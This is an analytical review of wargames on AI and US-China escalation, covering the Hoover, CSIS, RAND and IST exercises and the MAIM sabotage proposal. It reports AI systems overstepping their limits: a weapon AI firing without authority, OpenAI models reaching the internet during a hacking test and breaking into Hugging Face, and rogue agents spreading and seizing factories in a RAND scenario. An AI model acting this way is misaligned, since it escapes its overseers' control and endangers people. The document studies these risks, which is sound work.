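The paper also doesn't make clear which teams the two figures describe. A team could choose aggressive and de-escalatory orders together, and the paper gives no rule for classifying a team that did. In the earlier sample of 21 teams, the figure corresponding to 0.94 was 0.905, which is 19 out of 21, and no smaller group of teams could produce it. If the figure is a simple share of teams, all 21 teams counted as aggressive in the first move, and those that "began with de-escalatory options" cannot have been a separate group.

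Even if the gap is real, it doesn't show that a cautious start causes a cautious response. The experiment randomly assigned what each team read about the weapon, but the teams chose their own orders. A hawkish team would probably be hawkish in both moves, and making it hold fire in the first might not change what it wanted to do in the second.

### How many mistakes should the players have expected?

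The script mentions "hundreds of incidents" in three days. If there were 300, and the system made one threat assessment in each, it would make 45 to 90 errors at 70 to 85 percent accuracy, about 15 at 95 percent, and still about three at 99 percent, the best figure any team read.

Not every error leads to firing. The system might mistake an attack for harmless manoeuvring, which endangers the Americans but doesn't kill any fishermen. It might also wrongly flag a boat that its orders don't allow it to shoot, or a person might reject the target. The table below assumes, for illustration, that one error in ten ends in a mistaken shot.

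| Accuracy | Errors in 300 assessments | Mistaken shots expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 | 9 | over 99% |
| 85% | 45 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 95% | 15 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 99% | 3 | 0.3 | 26% |

On these assumptions, the scripted accident is close to certain with the less accurate system and would not be surprising even with the most accurate one. Players may have taken "95 percent" to mean that the weapon nearly always works, without multiplying the remaining 5 percent by the number of boats.

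The last column also assumes that errors are independent, which is probably wrong. If the system misreads one kind of fishing boat at dusk, it will tend to misread all of them at dusk. Errors would then come in clusters, making both three quiet days and several shootings in one evening more likely than the table suggests. The calculation also assumes that the system would perform as well in a real standoff as it did in testing, though it might do worse.

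The single accuracy figure also doesn't show how many of the system's alarms would be false. Most of the boats around the carrier group are harassing it, and few if any are about to attack. Suppose three of the 300 encounters are real attacks, and the system is right 95 percent of the time about both attackers and harassers. It would raise about 18 alarms, about 15 of them false. An officer with the final say would have to reject about five of every six alarms, in a crisis where missing a real attack could cost American lives.

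That is hard but may be possible. Three hundred incidents in three days is an average of one every 14 or 15 minutes, which would give people time to look at many of them properly. It is harder when a dozen boats and two fighters approach at once, which is also when the extra speed of full autonomy is most useful and a mistake is most likely.

### The same crisis from Beijing's side

Hoover later ran the game from the Chinese side. Keating (2026) describes a session from autumn 2025 in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, an article for Vox. Keating joined a bipartisan group of staffers and China policy specialists in a Washington conference room, where they played vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission advising Xi.

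The opening is nearly the same. The United States promises missiles to Taiwan, and China holds huge exercises. The carrier Abraham Lincoln then arrives to lead exercises with Australian and Japanese forces. Chinese militia crews have already fired at an American helicopter without hurting anyone. This time a Chinese naval commander asks to turn on an AI hub that coordinates the defences of all Chinese ships in the area. The hub was 95 percent accurate in tests, but no one has used it in combat.

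After some argument, Keating's group recommended using the system with a human in the loop. A few days later the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing some of those aboard. American politicians demanded revenge. The US Navy began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence reported that President Donald Trump was close to declaring a formal alliance and basing troops on the island.

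According to Keating, every group in the game kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. This fits what Schneider had reported from earlier sessions. But Keating doesn't say how many groups there were, and this was a single session whose players held similar Washington jobs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

The account also leaves open how the system fired if it needed a final order. The software may have ignored its restriction, or an officer may have given the order because the system had labelled an American ship as an attacker. A physical switch that cuts the firing circuit might prevent a repeat of the software failure, but it wouldn't stop an officer who believes a false alarm. Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official now at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Keating that meaningful human control requires, at a minimum, that a system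 never exceed the authority someone has given it. The scripted accident may be a failure of this kind, but the players couldn't investigate it and then choose a remedy.

*Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026) discusses how useful a human in the loop is if AI supplies all of that person's information. In the Hoover game, the system that asks for permission to shoot has also decided which boats are hostile. The value of the players' favourite safeguard therefore depends on whether the officer can see what a boat is doing in some other way, such as through a lookout with binoculars or a drone camera. None of the seven orders lets a team ask for a separate source like these.

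### What a scripted accident can test

Because the designers wrote the misfire into every play, the game can't show whether human control would prevent an accident or how likely one is. A team that orders its ships to hold fire no matter what still has to deal with dead fishermen in the second move, as does a team that asked for automatic fire. In the American version, this is because the president overrules the team's advice. The earlier version of the paper adds that the president chose fully automatic fire, so an accident in that setting is not evidence against keeping a human in the loop.

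There are good reasons for the design. If the accident happened only to teams that chose automatic fire, only the boldest teams would face a crisis in the second move, and nobody could tell whether their response came from the accident or from their temperament. The script also prevents cautious players from avoiding the problem the designers want to study, which is reasonable because a real president might also ignore good advice.

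The drawback is that players may not feel responsible. Advisers who warned against automatic fire can blame the president when it goes wrong, which might make them more willing to apologise to Beijing than officials who had recommended it. It is hard to tell from the published figures whether this happened.

A more serious gap is that every team faced an AI accident. No team read that a human gunner had killed the fishermen by mistake, and no team began the second move without a shooting. So the experiment can show how people respond after an AI weapon misfires, but not whether they respond differently because the weapon was AI. A team might find a software fault more forgivable than a sailor's mistake, since nobody intended it, or more alarming, since the same software is running on every ship. Adding a treatment with a human error in place of the malfunction would help settle this.

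In both versions, the players are also on the side whose weapon misfired, and they all know it was an accident. American players respond to an American malfunction, and players acting as Chinese commanders respond to a Chinese one. The script determines the reaction of the government that was hit, which has to wonder whether the attack was deliberate. If the main danger of an AI misfire is that the victim won't believe it was a misfire, the game leaves out the people whose judgement matters most. The designers could fix this with the material they have by giving one team the American account of the accident and asking another team, playing the Chinese leadership, whether it believes that account.

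The published version also stops after one response. Escalation takes at least two sides and usually several rounds, so whether a team's sanctions would calm the crisis or start a trade war depends on China's reply, which the experiment doesn't include. The first response still matters because a government can still treat the deaths as an accident at that point. The experiment has 48 examples of that response, while RAND's open-ended game had one example of each decision.

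Schneider's policy advice goes beyond what the game tested. The Hoover Institution's *AI and the Risk of Conflict with China* (2025) summarises an essay in which she recommends more training for officers on the risks and benefits of AI, better training for policymakers, and new cooperation with China on deconfliction (arrangements that keep opposing forces from clashing by accident). The game showed only that advisers' recommendations changed little when they heard that a crew was well trained. This doesn't undermine her advice, because a well-trained crew might still make fewer mistakes.

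### Americans playing China

The mostly American player pool is only a limited drawback for the original version, which is about how advisers in Washington would react. The players included people from the American government, military and intelligence services. Lamparth and colleagues say that their players came from many countries but that the sample leans towards the US perspective. The players' seniority may not matter much either. Schneider finds that expertise matters less the more a game is about broad strategy, and that many undergraduates play much like experienced officials.

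The player pool is a much bigger problem when Americans play the Chinese leadership. The players in Keating's session insisted on a human in the loop, as players of the American role also tend to do. Perhaps a commander in any country would want to approve a shot that could start a war with a nuclear power, but the players may instead have brought an American attitude to a Chinese role, and the session doesn't show which explanation is right. RAND's 2020 scenario, which also came from Americans, had assumed the reverse, that China would hand battlefield decisions to AI while the United States kept them with people.

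Schneider's experience with other games suggests that nationality can change the results. She says some foreign groups make more aggressive first moves than Americans do. In a game she ran about nuclear weapons, NATO players generally understood the risks of attacking an enemy's nuclear forces, while military officers in South America were more willing to attack those forces early. She suggests this was because they had not spent fifty years hearing about nuclear stability, as NATO officers had. China's officers have also had decades to think about nuclear weapons, but in a different system, so it is hard to guess which group they would resemble.

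*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a December 2023 session of a George Mason University adaptation of the Hoover scenario. American staff played China against two US teams, one made up of people and the other run by a language model. The human team threatened force, used offensive cyber operations and sent escorts through a Chinese blockade, and China backed down. The team run by the language model tried to limit the confrontation, and China attacked Kinmen and Matsu, islands that Taiwan holds close to the Chinese coast, in preparation for an invasion.

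Jaffer and Jones think the difference in signals probably shaped the outcome. They also warn that the Americans playing China may have been mirror imaging, or assuming that a rival reasons as they do. The concern is justified because many American strategists believe that firmness makes Beijing back down and restraint invites attack, and the players may have acted on this theory when choosing China's moves. A Chinese commander might have seen escorts breaking a blockade as a reason to hit harder, much as Beijing responded to the advance through Korea in 1950. The China team was also not fully separated from the human team's discussions, so it knew more about that opponent than a real government would.

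Specialists in the Chinese military can stop a team from ordering something that Chinese doctrine or equipment would rule out. RealClearWorld's *A Wargame To Take Taiwan, From China's Perspective* (2025) describes a two-day game at Syracuse University that August, in which 25 international experts, including current and former US officials, planned an invasion of Taiwan as Beijing. Such experts are less able to reproduce the pressures on the people they are playing. In Keating's session, the players acting as vice chairs could argue freely and then tell an imaginary Xi that the navy's new system had killed Americans by mistake. A real vice chair might wait for a better explanation before telling him, and the delay could matter more to Washington than the message itself.

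## The CSIS trial on knowing a rival's AI capabilities

In early 2023 the Futures Lab at CSIS ran two tabletop exercises to test how people treat a rival when they don't know how far it relies on AI, and whether that ignorance is enough to make a crisis worse. Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias published the results in 2024 as *Algorithmic Stability*. No AI accident occurs in the game. In Hoover's game, by contrast, players knew how accurate their own AI weapon was, and the script set the other government's reaction to it.

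### An invented crisis with a scripted enemy

The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They made decisions for Green State, which had a treaty with Orange State, a small country in a maritime territorial dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple could each retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. Green's policy was to deter Purple from attacking Orange while limiting the risk of a wider war.

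CSIS invented the countries so that players would bring fewer opinions about China into the room. That probably helped only so much, since an American official who reads about a large rival and a disputed sea is likely to think of Beijing. (Japan and the Philippines are closer matches for Orange than Taiwan is, because Washington has no defence treaty with Taiwan.)

CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups and gave both the same briefing, except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group learned what AI capabilities Purple had, and that they were roughly level with Green's. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how it fitted into Purple's decisions. The informed group therefore received reassuring news as well as more information. Players who learned that Purple was far ahead might have been more alarmed than players who weren't told what it had.

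The trial used a "1.5-sided" design. In a one-sided game, players respond to a script rather than an opposing team. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes one from 2017 in which 28 people with military experience had to respond to the downing of an aircraft. In a two-sided game, players face a live opponent. In the 1.5-sided version, the players think Purple is a live opponent, but the organisers have fixed its moves in advance. Purple climbs the escalation ladder, the series of steps from threats towards nuclear war, whatever Green does.

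As in Hoover's experiment, the fixed script makes the groups easy to compare but can't show whether a response would have worked. However, Purple seems to be a live opponent, so players still have to keep forces in reserve for its reply.

### The first round, before any shooting

Each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. The menu had six diplomatic, six informational, six military and six economic options, graded by severity from 1 to 6.

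Every player in both groups used more than one kind of tool. CSIS found no significant difference between the groups in the kinds of response they chose or in how severe those responses were.

In discussion, uninformed players pushed harder for diplomatic contact, both directly and through third parties, partly to reduce their uncertainty about Purple's AI. They also favoured moving ships and aircraft away from Purple to show they wanted calm. Informed players wanted talks too, but disagreed about whether to call for restraint publicly or warn Purple's elites privately.

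More diplomacy did not mean a softer response. The informed group picked the mildest options, mostly diplomatic and intelligence activities, 10 times, compared with 4 times for the uninformed group. Players used Level 3 options to test Purple's abilities and resolve. The informed group picked these 14 times (36 percent of its picks), and the uninformed group picked them 23 times (60 percent).

The gap at level 3 is weak evidence that uninformed players probe more. It would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03) if every pick were independent, but each player made three picks after talking to the rest of the room. It is also the widest gap among six levels, and the widest of six will often be large by chance.

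### Strikes on Orange, then on Green

In the second round, Purple fires about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Half get through, killing as many as 20 Orange personnel and four Green military advisers. Jamming and cyber intrusions also affect both countries. Purple says the attack was limited and threatens a broader one if either country responds.

Players now chose a military response and said which part of Purple's battle network it should hit. A battle network is everything a military uses to find and strike a target. CSIS divided it into five layers: sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making, and "effectors", meaning weapons.

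The groups' choices of layer again did not differ significantly, although their reasoning did. Informed players were drawn to the decision layer because they hoped that confusing the software that advises Purple's leaders would slow the crisis and give people time to respond. CSIS is less clear about the processing layer. It lists the layer among the informed group's preferred targets, but then reports that the group wanted to limit attacks on it for fear of killing civilians, since data centres often share sites with power and telecommunications equipment.

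Uninformed players preferred to hit weapons. They couldn't judge what an attack on Purple's software would do, whereas destroying weapons would leave Purple less able to retaliate. They also thought a physical strike would be quick, visible and easy to keep proportionate.

The third round is a regional war. Purple hits Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars, bomber airfields and submarine ports, and tries to kill Orange's leaders. Green loses 10 percent of its air and naval forces, and Purple hints at using nuclear weapons.

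Here, informed players chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out, while uninformed players chose a heavier conventional attack, arguing that Green should "escalate to de-escalate", or hit hard enough to make Purple stop. This was the only statistically significant difference in the trial. Both groups stayed below the nuclear threshold and rated the nuclear risk similarly.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, considers three ways a new technology might affect a nuclear crisis. Uncertainty about it could make leaders strike first or hold back, while certainty could tempt them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. In the CSIS game, uncertainty led players to talk about restraint in the first round and to hit harder in the third. The effect of uncertainty may depend on whether a war has started.

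### How large a difference could 29 players reveal?

A finding of "no significant difference" is informative only if the trial would probably have detected a real difference. If each group has 14 or 15 people who decide independently whether to choose a particular kind of response, a standard calculation shows that the trial would reliably detect only a very large gap, such as 25 percent of one group choosing it and 75 percent of the other.

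| True shares in the two groups | Chance that this trial detects the gap | Players needed per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% and 75% | 80% | 15 |
| 30% and 70% | 60% | 24 |
| 35% and 65% | 37% | 43 |
| 40% and 60% | 19% | 97 |

If not knowing about a rival's AI raised the share of officials who wanted a military response from 40 to 60 percent, this trial would miss the effect about four times in five. Most governments would want to know about an effect of that size. Lamparth and colleagues had a larger sample but still had the same problem to a lesser degree.

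The table also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The first-round percentages imply about 13 players per group, so some of the 29 may not have submitted a full set of choices. The players did not decide independently, and two exercises with two groups each would make only four rooms. Even if both informed rooms had chosen one way and both uninformed rooms the other, chance alone would produce a split that clean at least a third of the time.

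The positive result in the third round is also weaker evidence because CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. With six independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, there is about a one in four chance that at least one comes out significant even if there are no real differences. The third-round result is plausible and fits the players' stated reasons, but it needs repeating with more rooms. CSIS asks for more observations, a wider range of players and more people from outside the United States.

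### Is AI escalatory in itself?

Jensen and colleagues draw the broad conclusion that AI "does not pose risks on its own" and that the danger lies more in how people interact with algorithms during a crisis. They complain, with some justification, that earlier warnings rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames. RAND, for example, concluded from a single game that the speed of autonomous systems had caused escalation.

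Their main evidence is that uninformed players did not, on average, choose harsher responses in the first round. They reason that if AI made crises unstable, not knowing a rival's AI capabilities should have set off a security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself frighten its rival into doing the same. Uninformed players would then have responded more harshly.

They also expect AI to reduce uncertainty, which should support deterrence. They think it unlikely that Purple's warning software would mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack, as some players had feared. States often step up surveillance and rarely go to war, so a system trained on past cases would treat the flights as routine. A person would almost certainly check its conclusion too, because no senior leader is likely to leave every decision in a crisis to an algorithm.

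Purple, the rival, had AI in both groups, so the trial compares players who knew about its AI capabilities with players who did not. It cannot show whether AI itself is escalatory, and adding more players would not have changed that. The paper leaves a "no AI" treatment, the natural comparison for its claim, to future research.

A security dilemma may also have been present. Uninformed players feared that Purple would feel pressed to deploy its own forces if it noticed their extra surveillance, but they decided the surveillance was worth the risk. A security dilemma begins this way, and the game couldn't show whether it would have continued, because Purple's next move was scripted.

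The severity scores have a related problem. Fischerkeller (2021), in *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises?*, criticised earlier experiments by Jensen and Brandon Valeriano that were meant to show that cyber operations can calm a crisis, because the researchers had decided beforehand which options counted as de-escalatory and did not measure how an opponent would take them. The AI trial has the same gap. A level 3 probe is moderate on CSIS's scale, but Purple might see it as the start of an attack.

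The claim about warning software is reasonable for a system that only learns what usually happens. But a system that nearly always predicts peace is useless for warning of war, and a government that fears a surprise attack will probably accept false alarms rather than risk missing an attack. It is also uncertain whether AI will make things clearer. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites Edward Geist's argument that AI could improve deception and become a "fog of war machine". Geist thinks this might help nuclear deterrence hold, since neither side could be sure of finding and destroying the other's weapons. If so, AI could be compatible with stability, as the CSIS authors claim, but for a different reason than the one they give.

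Their conclusion also assumes AI that sorts intelligence and advises officials. CSIS's *Red Kraken* (2026) instead opens with OpenAI's models finding a way onto the internet during a test of their hacking skills and breaking into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to complete the task. That is hard to describe as a risk that comes only from people misusing good analysis, though it was not a crisis between states.

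### Blinding the other side's machines

The most useful warning in the paper is about what commanders choose to attack. Each side in a future war will want to cripple the other's algorithms, but some of the sensors and computers those algorithms rely on may also serve the other side's nuclear forces. A country that suddenly loses them may think a nuclear strike is coming. The extreme case is a "dead hand", a fast, automated system that the Soviet Union developed to launch nuclear weapons. If such a system mistook a conventional attack on its sensors for a nuclear one, people might not have time to correct it.

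In the second round, uninformed players said that if Green cut Purple's communications, Purple's AI would have to work from old information and might give its leaders even worse advice.

The third round reversed the problem, because Purple's strikes on satellites and radars partly blinded Green. The players still kept their response conventional, which is mildly reassuring about how people would act but doesn't show what a "dead hand", an automated nuclear retaliation system, would do.

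Jensen and colleagues suggest that rules on attacking the decision and processing layers of a nuclear rival's network may prove more important than limits on the number of weapons. They want American and Chinese officials to discuss such attacks before a crisis over Taiwan. This will be difficult because a government that explains its systems to reassure a rival also shows that rival how to attack them. In the trial, the informed players used what they knew about Purple's AI to work out how to confuse it.

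### Why a game without an accident still matters

Every strike Purple makes in this game is deliberate, and the players treat it as hostile, so the trial does not directly test whether malfunctions or machine speed make a crisis worse.

The trial does test a factor that would matter after an accident, which is whether officers know a rival's AI capabilities. Officers who know that a rival's patrol boats can fire without an order have some reason to believe that a shot was a malfunction, while officers who don't know this may see that explanation as an excuse.

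An accident in the Taiwan Strait would most resemble the second round, with a few people dead and a rival insisting that the violence was limited. In that round, ignorance of Purple's AI had no detectable effect on which layer players attacked or how much nuclear risk they saw. A clear difference appeared only after Purple had attacked Green's own territory, so perhaps governments would have some time after an accident before their ignorance became dangerous. But the uninformed players already leaned towards destroying Purple's weapons in the second round, which would have been the first deliberate attack of the war if the first shot had been a malfunction.

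## Exercises in which no one knows whether an AI or a state attacked

In the CSIS trial, players always knew that Purple had fired the missiles. A government may be much less certain who is behind a cyberattack by AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal through many steps without asking for instructions at each one. It then has to work out who or what caused the incident and whether anyone intended it, a process called attribution. In two exercises from 2025, players had to decide what to do about China before they knew the answer.

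### From a broken pump to a suspect

The operators of a water plant or a fleet of driverless cars would probably be the first to notice an attack, and they would see only machines behaving strangely. They would have to rule out an ordinary fault before anyone looked for an intruder. The US government might learn of the attack late, because it can't monitor most of these networks and depends on their owners to report what is happening.

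If the intruder is an AI agent, there are at least four possible explanations. A foreign state may have launched it, or criminals or terrorists may have. It may have been given a legitimate job and malfunctioned. Or it may be acting without orders, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Each explanation calls for a different message to Beijing. If China launched the agent, Washington would want to threaten or retaliate. If criminals did, it would want help from the Chinese police. If a Chinese system has malfunctioned, Beijing could help most by admitting it and switching the system off, which it is less likely to do after a threat. If nobody controls the agent, both governments need to quickly share what they know about how it spreads.

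A country can find out who built an AI without learning who used it. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises for senior German, Dutch and French officials in which criminals use a fictional government-backed model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The players knew that criminals were responsible, but a country attacked with FlowGPT might discover which government had backed the model and stop investigating before it identified the criminals.

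The weight of a clue depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than under the others. Suppose officials think there is a 50 percent chance that China is responsible, and investigators then find that the AI agents run on a Chinese model anyone can download. If China would use such a model in 60 percent of its attacks, and the other possible culprits in 40 percent of theirs, the chance that China is responsible rises only to 60 percent. A record of the orders someone gave the agents would be far better evidence, but it may exist only on the attacker's computers.

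### Twenty-six deaths in Los Angeles

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players respond to an attack without knowing whether an AI or a state is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four sessions of about two hours each, beginning in spring 2025. The players acted as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president on security. A facilitator played the national security adviser, who had called the meeting.

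In the first move, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. It has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. US intelligence reports similar attacks around the world. The players have to advise the president on who might be responsible and how to respond.

Players in every session argued about who was responsible, but they couldn't settle the question because RAND had deliberately withheld the answer. They described how they would respond in each case. They regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war that would call for an assertive response, which should also prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with Beijing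 immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread.

The players recognised that the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it to cooperate closely against an AI. Chinese officials who saw the mobilisation would also have good reason to think that a request for information about their networks was a trick.

So the players looked for "no-regret" options, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They could take these steps to gain time without accusing anyone.

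Players also made a less neutral request, for ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis. The worry is reasonable, but if deterrence meant sending warships towards Taiwan, Beijing might not be able to tell whether this was a precaution or the start of an attack. Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses, so a government in this position may feel more pressure to act when it has little evidence.

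In the second move, a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals. Players in all four sessions now considered international cooperation, including with China, vital. They wished Washington had already set up a back channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency.

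A back channel might not be enough. In one session, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. An American official calling Beijing would then need some way to prove that the caller was not the AI.

### What four sessions can tell us

The sessions had 50 players in total, 17 of them current or former government officials. The fourth session consisted entirely of officials, 11 in all, while the third had one official, two senior analysts and nine junior ones. These differences make it hard to treat the sessions as four repetitions of one experiment, especially since RAND also made small changes to the scenario between them. However, the same conflict between responses came up in very different groups, which makes it less likely that the conflict was peculiar to one group.

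The most useful finding is that the right policy towards China depends on who or what attacked. But this nearly follows from how the exercise was set up, and an official could have worked it out without playing. The exercise would have been more useful if it had shown which explanation people act on when they don't know the culprit. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players suspected China, or what each group finally recommended in the first move.

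The fixed script also removes the worst consequence of misidentifying the attacker. Every group learned in the second move that uncontrolled agents were responsible, whatever it had advised about China in the first. Nobody played Beijing, so a group that wanted to mobilise around Taiwan never had to deal with a Chinese countermobilisation or seek help from Chinese leaders who had spent the week preparing for war.

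### Which mistake would be worst?

The table below compares the true cause of the attack with the cause Washington assumes. It groups malfunctions with rogue AIs because nobody ordered the attack in either case.

| True cause | Washington assumes China | Washington assumes criminals or terrorists | Washington assumes nobody ordered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China ordered it | Correct, though a war may follow | Washington invites its attacker into a coalition | Washington tells its attacker how its networks are failing |
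| Criminals or terrorists | Washington threatens an innocent country and the culprits remain free | Correct | Blocking the software helps, but the culprits can try again |
| Nobody ordered it | Washington prepares to fight a country whose help it needs, while the agents spread | Police look for culprits who don't exist, while the agents spread | Correct |

The worst error is probably for Washington to blame China for an attack nobody ordered. That risks a war between nuclear powers and makes the original problem harder to solve. It may also be impossible to undo. Both sides in the Taiwan Strait gain from firing first, so an American mobilisation could provoke the Chinese attack it was meant to prevent. Beijing would deny responsibility, but Washington would have little reason to believe the denial, since Beijing would also deny an attack it had ordered.

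If the cyberattack is the start of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, a government that spends the first days helping China look for a rogue AI could lose the war.

How sure Washington should be that China is responsible before acting against it depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Suppose that wrongly treating China as the attacker does 100 units of harm, and failing to respond to a real Chinese attack does 40. Acting then does less harm on average only if the probability that China is responsible is above 100/140, or about 71 percent. If officials think an invasion is coming, they might put the harm from failing to respond at 100 as well, which lowers the threshold to 50 percent.

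In the earlier example, the Chinese model raised the probability to 60 percent, which is too low to justify acting in the first case but high enough in the second. Two officials could therefore agree about the forensic evidence from the computers in Los Angeles and still disagree about whether to mobilise, because only one of them thinks an invasion is coming.

No-regret measures, such as making military command systems able to survive a second cyberattack, also help here. If those systems can survive one, Washington loses less by waiting and can demand better evidence before it treats China as an enemy.

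### An accident that looks like sabotage

The uncertainty can also start inside an AI company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation held in Washington on 8 April 2025, alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium on emerging technologies. The scenario opens with ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory may have lost control of a system. This is followed by signs of foreign interference and infrastructure weaknesses, and then by a hint that China may have achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

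The participants played US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, as well as foreign actors including China. They had to decide which reports to believe and what response would be proportionate, while coordinating between agencies with different priorities. An intelligence agency, for example, might want to keep watching a suspected intruder to learn who it is, while officials responsible for infrastructure want to cut it off at once. The need to coordinate between agencies distinguishes this exercise from RAND's, where everyone belonged to one committee.

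In this scenario, a foreign attack and an accident could both have happened. A foreign intruder might have disabled a safeguard without meaning to release anything, or a system might have escaped for unrelated reasons while a spy was in the network. Evidence of Chinese hackers in the network would therefore not prove that they caused the loss of control.

Peter Huang, a participant, said afterwards that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for such situations. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that existing crisis procedures may not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. Its account lists the questions the teams debated but not their decisions, so the simulation is better evidence that the problem is confusing than that people handle it badly. The order of the clues also encourages suspicion of China. If the teams had heard about a Chinese breakthrough before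 the trouble at the laboratory, they might have interpreted both differently.

### When fear of falling behind rewards a first strike

The hint about Chinese AGI gives each government a motive for sabotage. If Washington believes Beijing is about to gain a permanent advantage, it has a reason to disable Beijing's AI project. Beijing knows this, so it has reason to suspect Washington when something goes wrong in a Chinese data centre.

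RAND explored this fear in Two Moonshots, a scenario in the same series as Robot Insurgency. As RAND's Rich Girven describes it, China announces a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within twelve months, while a US company says it has already achieved it and asks Washington for immediate support. Neither claim is easy to check. A separate report with the same main title, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), found that players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response.

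The more decisive leaders expect AGI to be, the weaker the evidence on which they would attack a rival's project. Suppose that falling behind would do a government 100 units of harm, and that an attack would bring 20 units of harm through retaliation and have a 50 percent chance of preventing the rival's breakthrough. The attack is worthwhile on average if the chance of a breakthrough is above 40 percent. If leaders think that falling behind would do 200 units of harm, the threshold drops to 20 percent. China's announcement might therefore tempt Washington to attack even if most experts expected the programme to fail.

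Intelligence Rising is a board game in which teams play governments and technology companies competing over AI. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful systems, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The game's developers say this concern has grown over time. Disruptions to the supply of computer chips tend to slow AI in the game without stopping it, so an attack may only cause a delay.

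Some strategists want to use the threat of sabotage to create stability. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each power would disable any rival project that threatened to give one country dominance. The fear of losing their projects is supposed to discourage countries from racing. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in RAND's newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, compares MAIM to a "hyperactive" form of mutually assured destruction, with a constant danger of pre-emptive action.

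The difficulty of attribution makes MAIM look even riskier. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a country would usually know that it had suffered a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a government whose AI project fails must decide whether a rival sabotaged the project or its own engineers made a mistake. If it wrongly suspects sabotage, it may retaliate against an innocent rival. Engineers who caused the failure would also have a strong incentive to blame China or the United States.

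Game theory offers some hope that the race need not lead to sabotage. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and works out the most likely actions and payoffs.

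Root then extends the model to include dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse or systems that don't do what their makers intended, and concludes that these could create conditions for cooperation to limit the technology's spread. If both governments think an uncontrolled AI could ruin them whoever builds it, each sees less to gain from winning the race and more from the other's restraint. But each government acts on its own estimate of these dangers and may not know its rival's.

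Scenarios like Robot Insurgency could help persuade officials that this shared danger exists. That is also a reason to be cautious about using them as evidence for cooperation, because the designers chose to make the culprit an AI that threatens everyone. If the second move had revealed a Chinese attack, the same players might have favored a larger navy instead of cooperation.

### Clues on a designer's timetable

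In these exercises, the designers choose what players learn and when. RAND gives players no answer about who attacked for a week, and then gives them a confirmed one. A real investigation would be messier. One agency might blame China with moderate confidence on the second day, a newspaper might publish the accusation on the third, and a company might dispute it on the fourth. The president might have to respond to public anger before anyone had confirmed who or what was responsible.

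A real forensic investigation could also be faster than the scripted one if the agents ran on a commercial AI service, because the company might have records of who started them and what instructions they received. It could be much slower if they ran on stolen computers in several countries, because investigators would need help from the computers' owners. Some owners might be in China, so the US might need the Chinese government's cooperation to find out whether it was responsible.

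By Schneider's reasoning, the week of uncertainty in Robot Insurgency might be a safeguard. She told The Record that tracing a cyberattack to its cause creates emotional distance, which gives leaders room to make calmer choices. She noted that cyber operations happen constantly but have stayed below the threshold of violent conflict.

That record comes mostly from attacks that killed nobody, so it may not apply to a case with 26 deaths and the prospect of more. But it also gives a reason to doubt the scenario, because cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting strategic effects, as Sulmeyer (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*. Attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do and to assemble enough experts for sophisticated, large-scale attacks. Capable AI agents would ease the shortage of experts, but they might make the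 effects even harder to predict, which would increase the chance of an attack going further than the attacker wanted.

Girven says RAND's series, which had reached 52 sessions across nine scenarios by autumn 2025, is meant to improve preparedness rather than predict events. Even an unlikely scenario, such as a global robot insurgency, can serve that purpose if the plans it inspires would also work in a smaller crisis. Better attribution, for example, would also help against ordinary criminals.

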